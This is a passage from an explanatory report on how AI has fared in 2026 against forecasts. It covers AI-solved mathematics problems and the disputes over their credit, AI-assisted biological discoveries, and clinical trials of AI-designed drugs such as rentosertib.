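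On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Its definition of an intern covers "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

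The definition leaves out much of what people expect of a researcher, or even a good intern, because somebody else chooses the task, defines it clearly and guides the work. OpenAI reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. It is fair to say that OpenAI met its goal on time by its own definition, but nobody outside the company can yet tell how close the system comes to a human intern.

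OpenAI's goal for 2028 is an automated researcher, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. This goal is harder to meet than the earlier one and just as hard to judge, because OpenAI has not published a test that would settle whether the system exists. The company says it is making strong progress. The target is also partly a plan, since OpenAI decides how many people and computers to devote to it. That makes its timetable more credible than an outsider's guess, but it also gives the company a reason to declare success.

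Company leaders sometimes take positions that don't suit their business. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend of the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### What expert panels expect

The most detailed forecasts from people outside the leadership of AI companies come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel answers new questions every month, each with written rules for deciding the result. For quantities, forecasters usually give low, middle and high estimates. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public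 and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about science for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. Biomedical scientists were not a separate group, so the answers about drugs probably come mostly from people who know AI or policy better than pharmacology.

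In one survey question, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted what share of the sales of recently approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, the median was 45% among superforecasters and 15% among the public. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected more than half of sales to come from such drugs, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

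Optimists argued that AI would become a standard tool, and that a single very successful drug could dominate sales. Pessimists replied that early AI-discovered drugs had done well in Phase 1 but no better than average in Phase 2. Forecasters also interpreted the question differently. Murphy and colleagues specify AI methods that became available after 2022, but some forecasters counted older machine-learning tools. Under the strict reading, a drug found in 2023 that went straight into trials would reach the market around 2031 at the usual pace, so even 5% by 2030 would require unusually fast approvals.

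A later wave, in June and July 2026, asked about health itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives forecasts for a world of slow AI progress and one of rapid progress:

| Median expert forecast | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
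| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

These gains would be very large but would fall far short of ending disease. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects half a million people to die of three infectious diseases in 2050. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high and can leave patients unable to get better drugs.

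The panel also expects slower progress in AI generally than company leaders do. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the panel rejects such dates. Industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, so the difference does not simply reflect who works with the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2050, assuming that such AI comes this century.

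Answers to such questions vary widely between surveys and with the wording of the question. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median forecast for "high-level machine intelligence" in the latest large survey of AI researchers is 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, is 69 years later, in 2116.

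Researchers who study automated AI research are also divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then at AI research. They disagreed about what follows, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample is small and far from random, because 182 people received invitations and ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations.

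The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in speed, so that six years' worth of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace would take two. Their estimate rose only to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Mathematics provides the clearest test of these predictions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In LEAP's second survey wave, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one or helping substantially to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI solved the problem concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

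Few people had expected a solution so soon. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems. In January 2025 the median forecast for the Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2033, though only 14 people had answered. Three months before the solution, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* on results that cast doubt on AI's promise for the fluid equations and pointed to a more human approach.

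In January 2025 Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and about two months off on the date, but a competitor solved it first. His promise about Isomorphic's trials, also made in 2025, was at least ten months too early, although he had inside knowledge of both projects. Two cases are weak evidence, but the difference between mathematics and medicine is what one would expect if physical work and regulation slow a field down.

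The official scores will look different because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, which takes at least two years from publication. Dan Mayland cites this delay in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* to explain why he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. If the Clay Institute accepts the solution in 2029, the median expert will score 0.01 on the 2027 question and 0.64 on the 2030 one, while Mayland will score 0.0004 and 0.36. Both will seem to have judged 2027 well, although the solution appeared before that year began.

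Events forecast at 20% should happen one time in five, so a single surprise doesn't show that such a forecast was wrong. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events generally happened about as often as collective forecasts predicted, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

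However, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's technical abilities. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard by that date. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed, though this meant solving only five of the fifteen problems.

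In spring 2026, forecasters estimated how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert estimate was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The same improvement in reasoning models lies behind most of these misses, so they are not independent, but they suggest that panels were slow to take that improvement into account.

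| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: his company helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | January 2025 | Mid-2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| LEAP experts: 33% on hard programming problems | Late 2025 | End of 2030 | Reached soon after the survey |
| Altman: intern-level research assistant | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
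| Hassabis: Isomorphic drugs in human trials | 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed; new date is the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI: core problems of aligning superintelligence solved | July 2023 | July 2027 | Not due; OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 |
| Altman: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not due |
| LEAP experts: 5% of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | Mid-2025 | 2030 | Not due; no full FDA approval by October 2026 |
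| Amodei: four major diseases "relics of the past" | November 2026 | November 2036 | Not due |

The contrast between fields is less clear than the table suggests, because different kinds of forecasters made the errors. In mathematics and programming, mostly panels underestimated the speed of progress, while in medicine a company leader overestimated it. The panel's forecasts for drugs have not yet come due, and they may also prove too slow. Company leaders see results before anyone else, as Hassabis's statement about Navier–Stokes shows. That advantage may grow, since most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves.

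The table's only entry on alignment began as a goal, which is due in seven months and is unlikely to be met. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep up with capabilities. If a company announced in 2027 that it had solved the core problems of alignment, forecasters would have no agreed way to score the claim, because no institution judges alignment the way the Clay Institute judges solutions to its prize problems.

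## Single discoveries credited to AI

Announcements of discoveries made with AI have much the same limits as medical case reports, which describe what happened to one patient. A case report can show that a recovery is possible, but readers cannot tell from it how many similar patients stayed ill, or whether this one would have recovered without treatment. To judge an announced AI discovery, a reader has to know what the AI proposed, what people had already published or told it, what the test of the idea measured, and how many other attempts failed, and companies usually disclose only some of this.

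### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

AI systems settled several famous problems in the autumn of 2026.

| Result | Released | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid | 8 September | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| The local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, is true | 26 October | OpenAI's models |
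| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | OpenAI's models and, separately, a Claude model at Anthropic |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force | 20 November | Two mathematicians, with heavy use of AI |
| The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, is true | 20 November | One mathematician with Claude |

Mathematicians did not know whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which no real fluid can do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents showed that they do. On 1 September, the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and some easier ones. On the Navier–Stokes question, it asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. After about 50 hours,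 nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about fluids with no viscosity (internal friction). Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other prize problems. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents did the mathematics, but people decided where to concentrate the effort after seeing partial results.

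Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

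The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Many arguments that other problems are hard relied on it. Anthropic says its model found the core of a refutation on 16 October with no human input, ten days before OpenAI published, so this is a rare case of two companies' systems reaching the same result separately.

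### What a computer check settles

All of these proofs exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. This matters because a language model can write a long proof that looks convincing but contains a mistake.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, describes three things that people still have to inspect. The author of a Lean file can add assumptions to the standard ones. The file can contain placeholders or shortcuts that let unproved steps through. And the statement in the code may differ from the famous conjecture, because a person has to judge whether the translation is faithful.

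Members of the Lean community checked the Riemann proof for problems like these. They compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the proof used no extra unproved assumptions, and compared its statement with the original hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools matched the statement to the one in Lean's standard mathematical library, and separate programs then rechecked the proof. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and the check took a day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

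Mathematicians can learn very little from a correct proof at first. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that people had found it very difficult to extract any understanding from OpenAI's 166-page manuscript. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks the November results by how well people had understood them. A related result on frictionless fluids has a readable proof. The new Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy but needs rewriting, and the Riemann proof existed only as Lean code.

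It may take months to find out whether these proofs contain new concepts. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians have since found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the proof uses things people had "toyed with" but not put together. His first impression was that Alpöge's proof works quite differently.

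### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes

On the night before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released proofs of three related results. One showed that the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, can break down under a smooth outside force. Alpöge did this work in his spare time. Tao (2026) pointed out in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the two had built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They also used AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, then rapid from mid-August.

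Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their direction and followed it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that the company's proof used the same broad approach, and that Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" else was working on it. He had also put his drafts into Codex. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them and did not get a clear answer.

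OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says the rumour was only that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the drafts from the productive weeks after mid-August came too late to influence it, but older drafts could still have done so.

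Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model had learned from the drafts, and Lean can verify only that the proof is valid, not where its ideas came from. The answer affects how much the AI contributed, because a model that had learned from the drafts would have received part of the idea from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even without the drafts, the model could have drawn on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, since the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour was also useful to OpenAI because it suggested that problems of this kind might be within reach.

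The dispute does not show how long mathematicians would have needed without AI, since both sides relied on it heavily. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium Prize Problem solved. AI may therefore have saved much less time than the problem's 90-year history suggests. The Riemann hypothesis seemed further from being solved, and thezvi notes that a week before the proof, forecasters expected a solution in 2035. But according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared with colleagues a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can fix them, AI may have saved only a year or two.

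Mathematicians usually share promising early results, and they consider it bad form to hear of a colleague's progress and race to finish first. Understanding AI argues that if companies with thousands of agents do this regularly, mathematicians will have to keep their work secret until publication. That could slow down the people whose ideas the agents build on.

### A CRISPR-like enzyme system

Two weeks later, a similar dispute began in biology, where no equivalent of Lean could settle even whether the result was right. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

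The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Biotechnologists use them as tools, and some bacteria use them to defend themselves against viruses. In bacteria, the gene for the enzyme often sits beside genes for a partner protein and RNA molecules that work with it, so an unusual neighbouring gene can be a clue to a new mechanism. Researchers also first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

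*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how AI agents searched public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes. Anthropic's scientists chose the family and gave the agents five examples. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 candidates, reduced these to 20 and wrote a detailed report on each. One agent, reading raw DNA, found a long series of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme gene, counted them and identified their resemblance to a CRISPR array.

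The scientists named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs mainly in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of units about 200 DNA letters long. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses anything unexpected. Human experts can spot the unexpected but cannot read billions of sequences. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis.

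The agents also found evidence that the array has a function. They retrieved data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by jumbo phages. The array's RNA was present at high levels, as separate short pieces. Nobody yet knows what the array's function is. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

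A laboratory test from outside Anthropic followed in November. Keith Robison, who works for the biotechnology company Ginkgo, reports in Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) that his colleagues made several of the predicted enzymes and found that they work as reverse transcriptases. The experiment cost about $14,000 at list prices. Ginkgo sells this testing service, so it had a reason to publicise the result, but it had no obvious stake in whether Anthropic was right. The test confirmed what the enzymes do chemically, but did not show what the whole system does for the virus or whether it could be used to edit genes.

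### The Copenhagen team's account

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published by The New York Times, reports that Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He says the team had identified the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly from the same 2022 data that Claude's agents used.

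The team had not published any of this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seemed to show Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew about them.

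Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and he told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that he has no proof Claude used it. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He also rejects the comparison with CRISPR and says the systems are retrons, a known type of bacterial and viral machinery that makes DNA from an RNA template.

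Goel notes that researchers had already identified the enzyme in a jumbo phage, so only the arrangement around it was new to the literature. ReNegade Therapeutics, where Mestre had been a consultant, filed a patent application in 2023 that included the enzymes he had found. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so the enzymes' sequences may have been available well before Anthropic's search, even if the application did not mention the repeats.

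Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude did not simply remember the answer. In the session transcripts, Claude examines the DNA and remarks on the repeats, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is fairly good evidence of how Claude noticed the pattern, but it does not show how much the five examples and the instructions had already narrowed the search. Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts.

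If another group had the prompts and examples, it could test this by giving them to a different company's model, trained before September 2026, that had never received Mestre's drafts. If that model also picked out the system, his drafts would not be necessary to explain the discovery. If it found the system only with certain examples, the people who chose those examples would deserve more of the credit.

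### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models, works mostly with published ideas. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks the hypotheses. Google presented the system in February 2025 with three biomedical projects.

In the first, the system looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose candidates from its list, and a laboratory tested them on leukaemia cells. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved the survival of one type of cell at 7 nanomolar, a concentration low enough to be realistic in patients. The idea was not new, as doctors had already tried binimetinib in a small trial of leukaemia patients. The system also proposed KIRA6, a research compound less studied in this disease,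 and it inhibited the cells too. These tests are an early step, because many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish do not help patients.

The second project concerned liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked the system for new treatments. It proposed three targets among the proteins that control which genes a cell uses. Peltz's laboratory tested drugs against all three on organoids, small clumps of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the targets reduced the signs of scarring without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which doctors already use against a type of lymphoma.

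Here too, much of the idea had already been published. Other researchers had tested drugs of vorinostat's type on the cells that cause liver scarring as early as the 1990s, and in 2015 they had proposed one of the three proteins, BRD4, as a target for treating liver fibrosis. The system contributed by choosing well from a large literature. This is useful because a drug that doctors already prescribe has a known safety record, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a target nobody had considered.

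The third project tested whether the system could reproduce a discovery that its makers could not have fed into it. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside protein shells, and they wanted to know why nearly identical pieces turn up in very different species. Their team had already found, in unpublished laboratory work, that the shells can attach to tails from many different viruses and that each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria. The researchers gave the system some background and asked it the same question. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer.

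The test was good because the system could not have looked up the secret answer. However, it had access to a 2023 paper by Penadés's group showing that these pieces of DNA take their tails from viruses. It only had to infer that they take many kinds of tail. Press coverage contrasted the system's two days with the team's ten years of work, but most of those years went into experiments, including those that proved the hypothesis, and the system did none of them. The project added nothing to what biologists knew about bacteria, because the team already had the answer. It did show that the system can make an inference that experts consider important.

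### Robin and the Virtual Lab

Robin, a system built by the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, goes further because it also interprets experimental results and decides what to try next. Nature published the work in May 2026. Two of Robin's agents search the literature, and a third analyses laboratory data.

People gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed making certain cells at the back of the eye better at clearing debris, and listed drugs that might do this. Researchers tested a selection by measuring how much material the cells took up. One drug, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, worked well. After analysing the data, Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

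FutureHouse presented ripasudil, a ROCK blocker, as a new idea for this disease. Scientists had already discussed ROCK blockers as treatments for other conditions of the retina, so the idea was close to the existing literature. The test measured one function of cells in a dish, and FutureHouse, which had built the system, also tested the system's ideas. Robin's main advance was in the process. Over two rounds, software chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while people did the laboratory work.

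The Virtual Lab is instead useful because its designers reported how many of its proposals they tested. James Zou's group at Stanford set up a team of AI agents with different specialities to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. John Pak's group at Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, tested the designs. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, Pak called the agents' plan "quite creative" but not outrageous.

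The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies instead of designing new ones, and chose which computer programs to combine. People set the goal and did the laboratory work. Pak's group made 92 of the designs. More than 90% of them were stable enough to produce and test, but only two stood out for binding to recent variants, a success rate of about 2%. That rate can be acceptable when designs are easy to generate and quick to test, but a report that described only the two best nanobodies would have made the results look much better.

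### Failures that nobody reports

Few projects give such clear counts. Tao has complained that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches their models tried without success, according to The Free Press Journal, even though dead ends often lead to later breakthroughs. OpenAI disclosed more than most about Navier–Stokes. Its agents attempted every open Millennium Prize Problem (six, according to Quanta Magazine) and produced about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. One success in six is not a fair estimate of the model's ability, because staff moved agents away from the other problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising. Anthropic's announcement of its enzyme search was mainly about one of the 20 systems that the agents had considered most interesting. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others were mistakes, already known, or not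 yet studied.

Unreported failures do more damage in biology than in mathematics. If a company's agents attempt a thousand conjectures and prove one, a Lean check makes that proof as reliable as if they had attempted only one, though the hidden failures still matter for estimating the cost and chance of success next time. Laboratory tests, however, sometimes give a positive result by chance. If agents propose a thousand drugs, none of which works, and the test wrongly passes 2% of them, the company has 20 apparent discoveries to choose from. A reader who saw only the best one could not tell that it was probably an accident. Repeating the test on those 20 drugs would expose most of the errors, so in biology a second laboratory's result is stronger evidence than another impressive example from the same company.

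Hindustan Times reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics since September, too many to be isolated examples. Far fewer biomedical discoveries are credited to AI, and the laboratory evidence for most of them comes from cells or molecules, several steps before a first human trial.

It is even harder to establish whether AI was needed. In two of the biomedical cases, human researchers already had the answer. AI therefore added nothing to what biologists would have known without it in the bacterial DNA case. In the ART case, it only made the answer public sooner, possibly by months, because Anthropic's announcement came before the Copenhagen team's own publication. This would be true even if Claude made the discovery entirely unaided.

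Peltz's liver project included a rough comparison with human judgement. He tested drugs for the AI's three targets alongside two that he had chosen himself. Two of the AI's three choices worked and neither of his did. This is weak evidence that the AI chose better, because with two successes among five choices, both would fall among the AI's three by chance 30% of the time.

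## Clinical trials of drugs designed with AI

Clinical trials avoid some of the problems that make single discoveries hard to judge. Companies normally register a trial before it starts, so a failed trial is harder to hide than an idea an AI agent abandoned. Most large trials randomly select which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or an older treatment, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the drug.

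A clinical trial tests a drug, not the method used to design it. If a pill designed with AI works, chemists without AI might have found an equally good one a year later. To judge the method, researchers need many drugs and a fair comparison group, and they don't yet have either. Much of the debate is therefore about two drugs, rentosertib and zasocitinib. Rentosertib, whose maker credits AI with both finding the target and designing the molecule, began its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. Zasocitinib is less clearly an AI drug, but it has finished Phase 3 with strong results.

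### How AI chose rentosertib's target and molecule

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs for unknown reasons and kills many patients. Two established drugs, Ofev and Esbriet, slow the disease but don't stop it. In one large trial of each, lung function still got worse in 70% of patients on Ofev and 77% of those on Esbriet, according to Fierce Biotech's *Taking on pharma giants, Endeavor links IPF drug to improved lung function*.

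*The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review of the field, describes how Insilico Medicine, a drug company listed in Hong Kong, used its PandaOmics software to look for a new drug target. The software combined molecular data from patients with lung fibrosis with text such as research papers and trial results. Part of it uses transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The scientists trained it on data up to a fixed date and had it predict which targets would later be of interest. They then filtered the predictions, keeping mainly kinases and receptors that were new enough to patent and that a small molecule could plausibly block. Kinases are enzymes that change how other proteins behave by attaching phosphate to them. From this short list, Insilico chose a kinase called TNIK.

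People picked the disease and the filters, and the software ranked candidates within those limits. Insilico's scientists write in *AI Meets IPF* that researchers had long investigated the protein TNIK. But according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), a lead investigator of the trials says nobody had linked it to fibrosis before.

A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. Like other kinases, TNIK holds its fuel in a pocket, and a drug that fills the pocket stops the enzyme working. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the software generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with the hinge, one side of the pocket, and had a water-repelling part to fill the deep end.

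*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that the chosen molecule reduced scarring in several organs in animals, and that a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found it safe enough to continue testing. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for final animal tests took about 18 months. Insilico says that its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods. If Insilico's comparison is right, AI saved between one and three years at the start of a process that usually takes more than ten years.

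### Rentosertib in patients

Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 IPF patients at 22 Chinese hospitals in a Phase 2a trial, a small first test in people with the disease. Seventeen patients took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, for 12 weeks.

The trial mainly tested the drug's safety. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 72% of patients on the lowest dose, 83% on each of the two higher doses and 71% on placebo had at least one adverse event, meaning any medical problem during treatment. Serious events that doctors attributed to the treatment were uncommon. The side effects that most often led patients to stop taking the drug were liver problems and diarrhoea.

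The trial attracted attention for a secondary result, the change in forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Forced vital capacity normally falls in IPF, but it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 mL.

Both averages are very uncertain because there were so few patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the true difference between the groups between slightly below zero and about 250 mL. The top dose also had the best result of the three doses tested, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the true effect. Patients' reports of their quality of life were inconclusive.

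Other experimental IPF drugs have done about as well in trials of this size. *Oral therapy GRI-0621 boosts lung function, repairs tissue in IPF*, in Pulmonary Fibrosis News, reports that lung capacity rose by 99 mL relative to placebo with GRI-0621 in a 12-week trial of 35 patients. A third drug, ENV-101, also improved lung function over 12 weeks in a trial of 41 patients, according to Fierce Biotech. Rentosertib's result was good enough to justify a larger trial, but it does not set the drug apart from its competitors.

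The first patient in the larger trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients over 40, at 47 sites in China, for 52 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors will know who is taking which. According to Respiratory Therapy, the main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines over the year, so the trial will show whether the early gain lasts. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) gives the end of 2029 as the trial's expected finish. According to the official registry, researchers should have the data for the main result by 30 October 2029. A lead investigator hopes for approval three to four years after the start, in 2030 at the latest, which would leave regulators little time to review the data.

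AI has no effect on the timetable for clinical trials. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company's fastest projects produce a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, Clinical Research News, 2026).

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics developed the molecule with Schrödinger, a maker of chemistry software, and later sold it to the Japanese drug company Takeda for $4 billion.

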